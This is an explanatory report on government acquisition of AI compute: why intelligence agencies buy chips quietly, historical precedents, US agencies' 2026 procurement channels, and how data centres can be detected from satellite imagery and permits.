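Nobody knows yet which of these is closer to the truth, and this uncertainty accounts for about half the spread in ChinaTalk's results. BIS could approve many licences, and could also interpret the exemption for recommender systems generously. That exemption could matter in Johor because DayOne, which runs the two largest sites there, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one company, probably ByteDance, and recommending videos is a large part of ByteDance's business. ChinaTalk models the delay in computing power, but expects the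 delay in the quality of AI models to be shorter because Chinese developers can copy others' work.

The next year may provide better evidence, but several things changed at once. American laboratories cracked down on distillation in the same months that BIS restricted compute rental, and Beijing could release the H200s in Hong Kong at any time. Chan told VOA that the two American measures should affect different stages of development. Less distillation would first slow smaller updates to existing models, while less rented compute would delay the large training runs needed for new flagship models. If Moonshot and Zhipu keep updating their models on schedule in 2027 but release flagship models months late, lost compute would be the more likely cause.

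## Why would a security agency buy computing power quietly?

Chip purchases by intelligence and military agencies are harder to track than those by companies, because the agencies publish little about their spending and may buy through intermediaries. An agency might want a lot of computing power to search intercepted messages, attack ciphers, simulate weapons or run AI models on secret data. It needs a separate reason to buy quietly, because secrecy adds cost and reduces the number of companies that can bid.

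### Four degrees of quiet

| Degree | What the agency hides | What outsiders may still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Classified budget | How much it spends on computing | The total for all secret work, if the government publishes one |
| Unannounced contract | The supplier, size and date of an order | That the supplier's sales have risen |
| Purchase through a cloud company or contractor | Who will use the chips | That the company has bought them |
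| Concealed buyer | Its identity, even from the seller | That one apparently ordinary firm has sold to another |

An agency can combine these. It might pay a cloud company from a classified budget under a contract that neither announces. The cloud company knows its customer, but Nvidia may know only that a cloud company ordered 50,000 chips. To hide the buyer completely, an agency needs a front company that misleads everyone on the selling side.

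It also matters whom the agency is hiding the purchase from. A purchase can be secret from a foreign rival but fully disclosed to a legislative committee. In other cases, the supplier can know more than the legislators do.

### Motives, and what each requires

An agency may want to hide what it can do. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal*, a study of secret military capabilities, describes a trade-off between showing a capability to gain political advantage and hiding it so that it still works in a war. Hiding makes sense if a rival could respond with countermeasures. A government that learned one of its ciphers was broken, for instance, would replace it. But a rival that knows how many chips an agency owns can infer little about which ciphers the agency can break, and can do little in response except buy chips too. This is therefore a better reason to hide what the chips do than to hide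 the purchase.

An agency may also buy quietly to avoid being refused, but this matters only if someone who controls the supply would object to the buyer. A Chinese military laboratory can expect a refusal, but an American agency buying American chips has little reason to fear one. Even a buyer that nobody would refuse may worry that news of a large order will make others hoard chips or lead a rival government to place a similar order. Hoarding is a danger when supply is short, as it was in 2026. A rival can match the order only if it can get the chips, which American export controls already make difficult for China.

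Secrecy might also keep the price down, if the order is large enough to raise market prices and the seller would charge a known government more. An order of $9 billion, the size of a recent US government request, would hardly change the price of chips, because it is about 1 per cent of the $764 billion that five American technology companies were expected to invest in 2026. Saving money is a more plausible motive for secrecy when an agency buys land, since an owner who knows that theirs is the last plot the agency needs can demand a very high price.

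An agency may buy computing power quietly to protect the site from spies, sabotage or missiles. Keeping the contract secret helps only if the paperwork would reveal the location before the building did, and a large data centre has visible physical signs. Secrecy may therefore protect the site only during planning and early construction, unless the agency puts its machines inside an ordinary commercial data centre.

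Finally, an agency may want to avoid objections from legislators, local residents or a supplier's staff. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google decided not to renew its contract. Secrecy helps only if the objectors could otherwise stop the purchase and don't find out in time. The purchase is hard to hide from a supplier's engineers, because some of them have to install and run the system. Outsiders will also struggle to identify this motive, since an agency avoiding its own legislature can still cite national security as its reason for secrecy.

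### What a large order tells a rival

The remaining motive is to avoid showing a rival that scale pays. An example with invented numbers shows how this would work. Suppose a rival government gives a 30 per cent chance to the view that large amounts of compute bring a military advantage. It believes that an agency with good private information would place a large order 80 per cent of the time if the view is true, and 20 per cent of the time if it is false. The agency is thus four times as likely to place the order if the view is true. In 100 such situations, the rival would expect:

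| | Large order | No large order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute brings an advantage | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| It does not | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

If the rival sees a large order, it knows it is in one of the 38 cases in the first column. The view is true in 24 of them, so the rival's belief in that view rises to 24 ÷ 38, or about 63 per cent. If the rival would start its own programme at anything above 50 per cent, seeing the order gives it a reason to start.

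The result depends on how strongly the order suggests that large-scale AI has military value. An agency may buy computers for weapons simulation or to replace old equipment, whether or not AI has that value. If the agency were only one and a half times as likely to place the order when AI has military value as when it does not, the rival's belief would rise to just 39 per cent. At the original ratio, a rival that was already 80 per cent convinced would move to 94 per cent, but it would probably have started its programme anyway.

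For this reason the motive was probably stronger in 2020, when even specialists doubted that larger models would keep improving, than in 2026, when companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that they will. The motive remains, though, because commercial spending shows only that companies expect compute to make money, while an order from a signals intelligence agency reveals something about its value to spies and soldiers.

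Secrecy can also backfire by making a rival more suspicious of an agency that isn't buying. Suppose the agency hides every large order and the rival knows this. The rival then learns nothing from seeing no order, and its belief stays at 30 per cent. If the agency has placed an order, that is better for it than 63 per cent. But if it hasn't, an open policy would have let the rival see that there was no order, and the rival's belief would have fallen to 6 ÷ 62, or about 10 per cent.

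Selective secrecy is worse, because a rival can learn from the agency's silence. If the agency announces small purchases to reassure people but says nothing about large ones, a rival that understands this habit will infer a large purchase whenever the agency is silent. The rival's belief becomes 63 per cent, the same as if it had seen the contract.

The rival also doesn't know how large the hidden order is. If the agency had announced an order for 50,000 chips, the rival could have planned to match it. If the rival thinks the order could be as large as 500,000 and prepares for the worst, it will aim for ten times what the agency bought. If the order leaks, the rival may treat the secrecy as further evidence for the view. If it thinks the agency is eight times as likely to place a large secret order when the view is true as when it is false, its belief would rise from about 30 per cent to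 77 per cent.

### Allied purchases of uranium

A private company sent the first large shipment of uranium for what became the American bomb programme, and did not disguise it. British scientists had warned Edgar Sengier, head of the Belgian mining company Union Minière, about what might happen if Germany got the ore from his Shinkolobwe mine in the Congo. According to the National Park Service, he sent about 1,200 tons to the United States in 1940, in barrels stamped "Uranium Ore — Product of Belgian Congo". He also hoped to protect the company's property and perhaps sell to a higher bidder.

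The US government was more discreet once it started buying. In March 1943 an army lieutenant arrived in Grand Junction, Colorado, with orders to contact the general manager of the U.S. Vanadium Corporation. The army and the company were to build two plants for treating mill waste and acquire land for a uranium refinery, according to Chenoweth. A vanadium company processing vanadium waste would have looked unremarkable to an outsider.

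In 1944 the United States and Britain formed the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium and thorium around the world. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build an American atomic bomb, chaired it. An agreement with Belgium, published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, gives "effective control" of the Congo's ores as an aim. The resulting contract covered ore containing about 3.4 million pounds (some 1,560 tonnes) of uranium oxide. In December 1945 Groves (1945) wrote to the chairman of the Combined Policy Committee that the Trust's member countries controlled 97 per cent of the output of the countries then producing uranium.

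The Nuclear Museum, an online history of the Manhattan Project, says Groves wanted to deny uranium to the Soviet Union and other countries. It adds that the project transferred tens of millions of dollars to his personal bank account to keep the spending secret and avoid oversight by Congress. He used the money to buy mineral rights and to pay for an intelligence operation that surveyed the world's uranium deposits.

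The uranium case therefore supports two motives for buying quietly: securing the supply before a rival could, and avoiding objections at home. Belgium, the seller, knew who was buying. Groves may also have wanted to keep the Soviet Union from learning that a bomb was feasible, but neither the agreement nor his letter gives that as a reason.

An agency could not do the same with AI chips. Stored uranium ore keeps its value, but the world's AI compute doubles about every seven months. Even if an agency owned 10 per cent of it, its share would fall to about 3 per cent a year after it stopped buying. The United States can also keep chips from a rival more cheaply by refusing export licences.

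### Soviet titanium for an American spy plane

In the late 1950s the CIA began looking for a successor to its U-2 spy plane, which Soviet radar had tracked from the first mission. It chose Lockheed's A-12, which would fly at more than three times the speed of sound. Air friction would heat most of its skin to between 260 and 315 degrees Celsius, too hot for aluminium. Steel was too heavy, so Lockheed decided to make over 90 per cent of the airframe from a titanium alloy.

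Titanium was scarce when Lockheed built the A-12 spy plane for the CIA, and at first the company had to reject 95 per cent of the alloy its supplier delivered. *Archangel*, the CIA's official history of the aircraft (Robarge, 2012), says the programme got some of the metal covertly from the Soviet Union, which had the largest known reserves. The CIA wanted the plane to photograph the Soviet Union, so Moscow would presumably have refused to sell if it had known what the metal was for.

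This is the clearest historical example of a concealed buyer, which hid its identity to avoid being refused. But the evidence is thin. Robarge does not say how much metal the programme bought or through whom, and the only source he cites for the purchase is a memoir by Ben Rich, a Lockheed engineer, and Leo Janos.

The evidence that the CIA wanted to protect the site is stronger. Lockheed could not test the plane at its factory in Burbank, California, because the runway was too short and the place was "too public". The CIA chose a secluded site in Nevada that lacked housing, fuel storage and a long enough runway but offered the best security. Trucks took the planes there in crates 35 feet wide. When an oncoming bus grazed one of the crates, project managers quickly paid nearly $5,000 for the damage so that no insurer or court would investigate.

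The price rose despite the secrecy. Lockheed originally quoted $96.6 million for 12 aircraft, or about $8 million each. The CIA later cut the order to 10 at a total cost of more than $161 million, about twice as much per plane. Technical difficulties caused most of that increase, so the increase is weak evidence of what an open buyer would have paid.

An American agency can get AI chips today much more easily than the CIA could get titanium, because the leading chip designers are American. Chinese buyers face the CIA's problem. Huawei apparently used Sophgo as a front to obtain TSMC chips, roughly as the A-12 programme had used fronts to obtain titanium, but this time the United States was the state that would have blocked the sale.

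### The supercomputers China left off the list

The Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers published every June and November, measures speed at 64-bit arithmetic, and operators decide whether to submit results. In June 2019 China held back its newest Shuguang machines, which were more than 50 per cent faster than the best American ones. Unnamed sources in South China Morning Post's *China ‘has decided not to fan the flames on supercomputing rivalry’* said that officials did not want to make trade tensions worse. HPCwire (2019), a trade publication, heard that China was worried about attracting scrutiny and facing the same sanctions as Huawei.

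BIS still put the Chinese supercomputer maker Sugon on the Entity List, the day after that month's supercomputing conference ended. According to MIT Technology Review's *Supercomputing's just become the latest front in the US-China trade war*, the Commerce Department said Sugon had acknowledged that the Chinese military was among its customers. That gave American officials a reason to act that did not depend on a ranking.

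In March 2021 two Chinese machines passed one exaflop before any American supercomputer had. China submitted neither to the Top500 ranking. A month later BIS added seven more Chinese supercomputing organisations to the Entity List. The Next Platform, which reported the results that autumn, found no single confirmed reason why China hadn't submitted the machines. Its contacts mostly blamed politics, but some suspected that China did not want to take first place only for a new American machine, Frontier, to overtake it within months. Another theory was that China wanted the ranking to matter less.

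Later evidence makes fear of sanctions the most likely explanation. Ling's *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries* reports that Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the Top500, speculated in 2023 that a Chinese machine in first place might lead the United States to restrict more technology. The Global Times editorial *Supercomputing becoming a 'covert war?'* (2024) said that Chinese companies that do well on the list risk being blacklisted. Global Times is a state newspaper and has reason to blame Washington, but Dongarra has also said that Chinese researchers told him they weren't permitted to submit.

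The silence also raised suspicion, as expected from the numerical example. Scientists knew of the two machines because Chinese researchers had described work done on them in papers for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for scientific computing, but they did not know how many others there might be. Dongarra thought China might have three exascale machines, more than any other country, and in 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal, "The Chinese have machines that are faster" (Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*). In its editorial, the Global Times complained that speculation about China's hidden strength was growing. Estimates in Data Center Dynamics' *China publishes list of its most powerful supercomputers* put the two known machines at 1.05 and 1.3 exaflops in sustained use, close to Frontier's speed.

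China returned to the top of the TOP500 list in June 2026 with LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) puts its speed at 2.198 exaflops, against 1.809 for El Capitan, the fastest American machine on the list. According to The Next Web's *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips*, Dongarra heard that LineShine had no government funding, which left its designers free to submit it to the list. That is hard to reconcile with a report by Shenzhen Government Online (2026) that the machine is housed in a national supercomputing centre, whose director led the design.

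A simpler explanation is that China had less to lose by disclosing LineShine. The system uses Chinese processors, so the United States could not stop it by withholding American ones, and BIS had already listed the Shenzhen centre in April 2021. China was also selective about what it revealed. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) describes the core count and memory in detail, but notes that the builders did not state who made the processor or by what process. American officials could use the missing information to find a supplier to restrict.

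This pattern supports the idea that the motive is to avoid being denied supplies, though China may also have returned to the list because it wanted recognition. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California, quoted in The Standard's *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026), thinks China wants to persuade the world that export controls are useless. Absence from the list doesn't prove secrecy, because most of the big American cloud companies don't submit their AI systems. LineShine came only fourth on a test closer to AI work.

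### Reasons to buy openly

An agency that buys secretly can seek offers only from suppliers it trusts, while a public request is open to any qualified supplier. Secret buyers can still hold competitions, as the CIA did between Lockheed and Convair for its spy plane. But an open request might attract more than two bidders, and new companies are the least likely to hear about a secret one.

Openness can also help a buyer get scarce chips. TSMC's newest lines are booked years ahead, so a buyer has to claim capacity early. Suppliers are also more willing to build factories when they have firm orders, which an agency can provide by committing years ahead. The agency could instead ask a cloud company to reserve chips in the company's name, but the company might not risk a very large order without a public commitment from the government.

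The military argument for openness is that a capability cannot deter a rival that doesn't know about it. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, illustrate this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a device that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, but has not yet announced it. War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, counts the American decision to reveal the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft near the end of the Cold War as a success, because such disclosures can make a rival doubt its defences and waste money. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, adds that a rival may spend money countering a capability it only partly understands.

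To deter a rival with computing power, an agency has to convince it that having more brings a military advantage. A rival that believes this has a reason to buy its own, so the agency may prefer to hide the advantage by buying quietly. Whether to announce or hide a purchase depends largely on whether the rival can respond. Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could duplicate it and when the adversary may be unable to counter it. American chips meet the first condition because an agency can buy more of them. If export controls keep China from matching a large purchase, they make it safer for the United States to announce one. But if China can rent or smuggle enough chips to keep up, an announcement is more likely to speed up a race.

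Legislators also need to know about a purchase to judge whether it is worth the money. A committee can examine a classified budget in private, but its members cannot easily ask outside experts whether the agency is paying too much or needs the chips at all. If the agency records the chips only as part of a general contract for cloud services, even the committee may not learn how much computing power it has approved.

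## How do intelligence and military agencies obtain large amounts of computing power?

In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced AI chips for American spy agencies. This remains the best-documented case of a government trying to buy AI compute quietly, although the report relied on unnamed current and former officials. Steven Cheung, a White House spokesman, declined to discuss the matter and complained of "selectively sourced, unverified claims", but did not deny that the request existed.

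### What the $9 billion was to buy

The money was partly for chips and partly for facilities to house them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a reprint of the Times report, describes a plan to provide more facilities for Nvidia's Grace Blackwell "superchip", which joins Blackwell AI processors to a general-purpose processor called Grace. Nvidia's main Grace Blackwell product is a cabinet with 72 Blackwell processors. It draws about 120 kilowatts, as much as a dozen eight-chip H200 servers. Fans can't remove that much heat from one cabinet, so it needs liquid cooling. Many older data centres lack both the pipes and the electrical supply for these cabinets.

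The agencies do their secret work in a classified cloud, which a commercial provider runs in data centres physically separate from its public service. These data centres follow stricter security rules and never connect to the public internet. Cloud companies already own commercial sites that they could convert, but they would have to cut them off from outside networks and satisfy security officials about the buildings and staff. The Times reports that companies can't do this quickly, so the agencies would wait a long time for the new systems even if Congress approved the money immediately.

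The administration was also "reprogramming" a smaller sum, $800 million, to get some computing capacity sooner. Reprogramming means moving money from one approved purpose to another.

Officials blamed a chip shortage, and chips were scarce in 2026. But the Times adds that the agencies had not set aside enough money in earlier years to build facilities for the newest chips. Constantin (2026) writes in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that the constraint is "not chips but clearance". That is probably an overstatement, since a cleared building is useless without chips. Still, an agency that received 10,000 Grace Blackwell processors tomorrow might not have a facility that could run them.

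### How the shortage limited the choice of models

The Times reported that the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies on classified networks had trouble testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT because those versions needed Grace Blackwell systems. Anthropic's Mythos ran more efficiently on the new chips but could also run on the previous generation.

This was awkward for the White House because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use the company's models. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorised the NSA to keep using Anthropic's model. In May officials said that a classified contract was nearly ready, with a provision to keep the model away from Americans' data. The NSA had remained dependent on Anthropic partly because it lacked suitable hardware, even though another part of the government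 was trying to drop the company.

Agencies could also have run newer models on their unclassified networks, which use ordinary commercial data centres. Former intelligence officials warned that this could expose secrets. Even a question to a model can be sensitive if it reveals whom an agency is watching.

By September some military users had newer models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying that the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work to models from companies other than Anthropic. He said that users of Maven, the military's targeting and intelligence software, had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and preferred them to Anthropic's model. That suggests the hardware problem had eased for Maven, but this evidence doesn't cover the CIA or the NSA.

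Both chips and software limited the government's use of AI. An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing software features, such as the ability to build AI agents.

### Did Congress approve the money?

No approval of the $9 billion had become public by early December 2026. The Times did not say which year's budget the request was for. If it was for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October, Congress had probably not yet approved the money. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), a law firm's account from late November, reports that the House had passed three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate none. A stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels.

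Stopgap funding laws usually prevent the Pentagon from starting new programmes. The White House had asked for exceptions in the next one. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* names exceptions for munitions, a battleship and missile defence. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) warns that the Pentagon might have to operate on a stopgap for the whole year.

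Congress also passes an intelligence authorisation act each year, which sets out what the agencies may do and spend but doesn't supply the money. In July the House Intelligence Committee (2026) said its bill would provide for "significantly increasing funding" to give agencies more access to the most advanced AI models. The public version gives no sum, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026).

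The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) gives the total request for the National Intelligence Program as $81.9 billion and leaves the details to a classified annex. A $9 billion purchase of computing power would be 11 per cent of that total, if it were included, but an outsider couldn't identify it from the total alone. Congress could therefore approve the purchase without the public learning of it.

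Some members of Congress doubt that they see all intelligence spending. According to the House bill, a "significant" amount of intelligence funding does not appear in the budget documents sent to the committees. The bill requires the agencies to report the full cost of every programme. Federal News Network reports that only one intelligence agency has passed a financial audit without reservations, although the law has required audited accounts since 2014.

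### A tenth of one quarter's sales

Nvidia reported $89 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026. The secret request is about a tenth of that, or 2.5 per cent of a year's sales at the same rate:

9 ÷ 89 = 10.1 per cent

9 ÷ (4 × 89) = 2.5 per cent

Both figures are upper limits on the agencies' share of Nvidia's sales, because some of the $9 billion would go to builders and other suppliers.

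A rough conversion into chips gives a similar result. If each Blackwell processor costs $75,000, including its share of the server, network and building, the request would pay for 120,000 processors, equal to about 270,000 H100s by total processing performance. That is 1.4 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide in May 2026. If the agencies took 14 months to get the processors running, the world total would double twice in that time at its recent growth rate, and their share would fall to about a third of one per cent.

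Given these numbers, avoiding a price increase is a weak motive for secrecy. A 10% increase in demand in a single quarter might lengthen the wait for Nvidia's chips and raise prices. But the agencies couldn't take delivery that fast, because most of the buildings that would house the chips don't exist yet. Spread over two or three years, the order would be too small for Nvidia's other customers to notice.

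The Pentagon has asked for far more money than the spy agencies, and an official told DefenseScoop that government-owned infrastructure would "maximize federal buying power". The idea is to replace scattered purchases with large ones to give the government more bargaining power on price. This is a reason not to hide the size of an order, because the government can use it to bargain only if the seller knows it.

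### The Pentagon's open request for $46 billion

The Pentagon's request is in its published budget for 2027. It calls the initiative AI Arsenal, and the administration says it "shifts away from fragmented computing systems" towards a single government-owned one, as MeriTalk quotes. In May the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti went through the budget documents and published a breakdown:

| Item | Request |
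|---|---|
| Supercomputers and AI chips | $29.5 billion |
| Data centres, including cooling, power and rooms for secret work | $12.3 billion |
| Modular data centres, cabling and encryption equipment | $4.2 billion |
| Total | $46 billion |

A rival government could therefore learn the planned size of the programme, and how much would go on chips, without spying. The budget line for chips and supercomputers alone is more than three times the whole secret request. RIA Novosti also found $2.4 billion for classified programmes of "AI deterrence", so even the open budget has parts outsiders can't examine.

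The administration has not secured the $4.2 billion it requested. It put the request in a separate $350 billion defence package that it hoped to pass by reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* notes that the regular budget includes none of the money. By December the package seemed to have reached a dead end, Defense Daily reports, and Democrats were about to take control of Congress.

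Senate Republicans tried to rescue part of the request by moving almost $69 billion into their regular defence bill, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Their priorities included missile defence, autonomous systems and munitions. House appropriators had already called the administration's funding strategy "risky and uncoordinated". Because the request was public, legislators had something definite to criticise, which is one drawback that a secret request avoids.

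### Renting from cloud companies

American agencies run most of their classified AI models on Amazon's cloud. Amazon buys the chips and owns the buildings, and the agencies pay for what they use. In 2025, Amazon announced a $50 billion upgrade to its computing services for the government, more than five times the size of the secret request.

Even someone who had seen an agency's accounts could underestimate how much computing power it uses, because cloud credits let the agency use it without paying from its budget. *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026) reports that Amazon offered American intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in such credits in June.

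Other companies want a share of this market. In July CoreWeave, which rents Nvidia chips to large AI laboratories, announced a partnership with the defence contractor Leidos. CoreWeave will put its platform inside sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the sealed rooms in which agencies store and analyse secret intelligence. Leidos will handle official accreditation, secure design and defence against hackers, which Constantin says a commercial cloud provider cannot do on its own. This could add chips faster than building another classified cloud, if the existing rooms have enough power and cooling.

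In May, the Pentagon announced agreements that allow eight companies to offer AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, its categories for secret and more sensitive systems. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Oracle, Amazon Web Services, SpaceX, Google, Nvidia, Reflection and Microsoft. The agreements are mainly for putting models on those networks, but the companies must also provide resources to run them. Oracle says it already operates ten cloud regions for the US government and its customers, some of them for top-secret work.

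In a June memo, President Trump told the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with leading AI developers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*).

### Owning the machines

Some agencies have their own hardware. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, has built a set of GPUs called the Ultra Dense Environment to test AI models before using them, according to Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says*. The agency's director, Chris Scolese, disclosed it.

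Agencies can also get computing power from government laboratories. El Capitan, the fastest American machine on the TOP500 list, is at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California and is mainly used to simulate nuclear weapons. The laboratories also work for spy agencies. The House Intelligence Committee's bill would cut off intelligence funding to any national laboratory that admits visitors from countries such as China, Russia and Iran, which implies that laboratories receive such funding. A laboratory machine can therefore do secret work even if its speed is public.

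The military also has land, and the Pentagon is already leasing sites on bases to private companies for data centres, according to Raw Story's *'It's just not right'* (2026), which relays a Politico report. *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026) reports that the House defence spending bill would require scrutiny of such projects. The Army received 200 proposals after an open call for ideas from industry and is going ahead with data centres among other projects, according to *The Army wants to build a better data center* (Myers, 2026). However, a data centre on a base does not necessarily serve the base, because its owner may rent the chips to other customers.

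The FBI has used the most open method. *FBI Issues Amendment to RFP for AI Hardware Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026) describes the bureau's request for bids on SAM.gov, the US government's public website for contracts. The bureau wants AI servers, networking equipment and complete systems as large as a rack or a group of racks, and it has published its answers to bidders' questions. It expects to sign two to four contracts worth up to $88 million altogether, about a hundredth the size of the spy agencies' request.

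| Channel | What the public knows | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| The $9 billion request | The sum and purpose, through a leak | Number of chips, sites, each agency's share |
| Amazon's classified cloud | That agencies rely on it, and Amazon's planned investment | How many chips each agency uses |
| CoreWeave and Leidos | The service and the kind of customer | How much each agency will use |
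| The Pentagon's eight agreements | The companies and the security levels | The value of each agreement |
| Government laboratories | The speed of the machines that laboratories submit to rankings | The secret work they do |
| The FBI's tender | The equipment, terms and maximum price | The data and models it will run |

### Priority orders

The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the US government to put its orders ahead of those of a company's other customers, so an agency that needs scarce goods quickly may be able to get them first. BIS administers this priority system for industrial goods. Congress has to renew the law's main powers periodically.

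An agency uses the system by giving a contract one of two ratings, DO or DX. The company must generally accept a rated order. If it can't fill all its orders on time, it must fill DX orders first, then DO orders, then unrated orders. It also passes the rating on to its suppliers, so that they prioritize the parts it needs.

Suppose Nvidia can ship 1,000 Grace Blackwell cabinets in a month and has promised them all to cloud companies. If the NSA placed a rated order for 50, Nvidia would have to supply those and make some of the cloud companies wait. An order through Amazon would work much the same way, with Amazon passing the rating on to Nvidia. Either way, Nvidia would ship only 1,000 cabinets that month. The law doesn't bind TSMC's factories in Taiwan, and it can't make a secure data centre available any sooner.

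The Pentagon routinely uses these ratings for military goods, so using one for AI servers would not be a dramatic step. The Times describes officials responding to the shortage with a budget request, reprogrammed money and a model that could run on older chips, but it mentions no priority order. This is only weak evidence that agencies haven't used one, because a rating is a detail in a contract and agencies rarely announce it.

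The best-known use of the Defense Production Act for AI gave officials information about private computing power but did not give them any chips. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Act to make companies report their largest training runs to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Chinese military tenders

Chinese military units publish records of some of their purchases. *Silicon Twist* (Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, 2022), a CSET study, examined records from 2020 and identified 97 individual AI chips. Nearly all were designed by American companies such as Nvidia, Xilinx and Intel. The study found no orders for high-end AI chips from Chinese designers.

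The United States restricted sales of the best chips to China in 2022, but the Chinese military continued to issue tenders for them. Reuters reported in January 2024 that a military unit in Wuxi had sought three Nvidia A100s in October 2023 and one H100 in January 2024. The military's notices often left out important details, and Reuters could not find out who had won the orders.

Ninety-seven chips could support a few research projects but are far too few to train a large model. The Chinese military may have had more computing power than this, because public tenders leave out secret purchases, time on a national supercomputer, and chips rented from Chinese cloud companies. The records are good evidence that military units wanted American chips and could seek them publicly through ordinary suppliers, but they are a poor guide to how many the military had. They also predate the recent growth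 in Huawei's production.

### Two American partners

Australia chose a method similar to the American one. In July 2024 its government announced that Amazon would build a top-secret cloud for its defence and intelligence agencies, at a cost of at least A$2 billion over a decade. The government kept the locations of the cloud's three data centres secret.

Israel appears to rely more on its own systems. The Egyptian news site El Balad, summarising a report in the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, describes specialised army units that build data analysis tools without depending fully on commercial clouds. The army still uses some foreign services, and El Balad mentions reported limits on its access to Microsoft's Azure cloud. This account is second-hand and gives no figures for chips or spending, so the size of the programme is unclear.

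### How quiet is the buying?

American agencies mostly use milder kinds of secrecy. They hide the spending in a classified budget or buy through a cloud company, which often advertises the service. None of the American cases involves a front company like those the CIA apparently used to get Soviet titanium, presumably because American suppliers are willing to sell.

Much of the secrecy also seems to come from habit. Intelligence budgets are classified by default, so a large NSA purchase would be secret even if nobody had thought about what it might reveal to China. The Pentagon published a request five times as large, which it probably would not have done if officials had been determined to hide the government's demand for AI chips.

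However, the public evidence over-represents certain kinds of purchase. Companies announce classified services to attract customers and investors. Officials may leak news of a shortage because they want Congress to pay for more chips. Tenders show what agencies were willing to buy openly. A purchase that the supplier didn't announce and no official leaked would not appear in any of these sources, and nobody outside government can tell how many there have been.

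## Can a large stock of AI chips be kept secret?

An agency can hide its spending on AI chips in a classified budget, but it still has to house, power and cool the chips, which makes a large data centre hard to hide. Its users and purpose are much easier to hide, because a building full of Nvidia processors looks the same from outside whether it runs a chatbot or searches intercepted messages.

For example, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry in a public database of AI sites, gives the location, owner, power capacity and approximate computing power of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. It also names Google DeepMind as the user, but only as speculation.

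### Signs of a data centre

| Sign | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | How many chips a company bought | Where the chips are and who uses them |
| Orders for memory, servers and cooling equipment | That somebody is building on a large scale | The final customer |
| Building and air-quality permits | The address, the backup power and sometimes the owner | Whether the plans will change |
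| Satellite images of construction | Where a site is and how fast it is growing | Who will use it |
| Cooling equipment and power connections | Roughly how many chips the site can run | What the chips do |
| Staff and leaks | The user and the purpose | Often the exact numbers |

Larger sites have larger physical signs, such as their power use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* equates a gigawatt with the electricity use of around a million American homes, so those chips would use about as much electricity as 130,000 homes.

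Evidence about who is using the chips, and for what, usually comes from people. Scher and Thiergart list spies, whistleblowers, accidental leaks and interviews by international inspectors. The public knows about the American spy agencies' $9 billion request only because officials talked to a newspaper.

### How Epoch AI finds sites

Epoch AI's researchers find sites through company announcements, news reports, other organisations' databases, social media posts and their own earlier work. They then study the sites using satellite images, permits and company statements. The *Methodology* for Epoch's data centre database describes a search that began with a New York Times report about Amazon data centres in Mississippi. The researchers knew only that some were in Madison County. They searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, found several large buildings, and compared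 them with an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana.

Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The cooling units also allow an estimate of the computers' power use:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power the computing equipment draws. The formula divides by an overhead because the cooling system also removes heat from lights and power supplies. To get the whole facility's power, the researchers multiply IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for most others.

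A count at one building in Omaha found seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. A model put the building's cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, close to the 211.7 megawatts calculated from the water flow stated in a permit.

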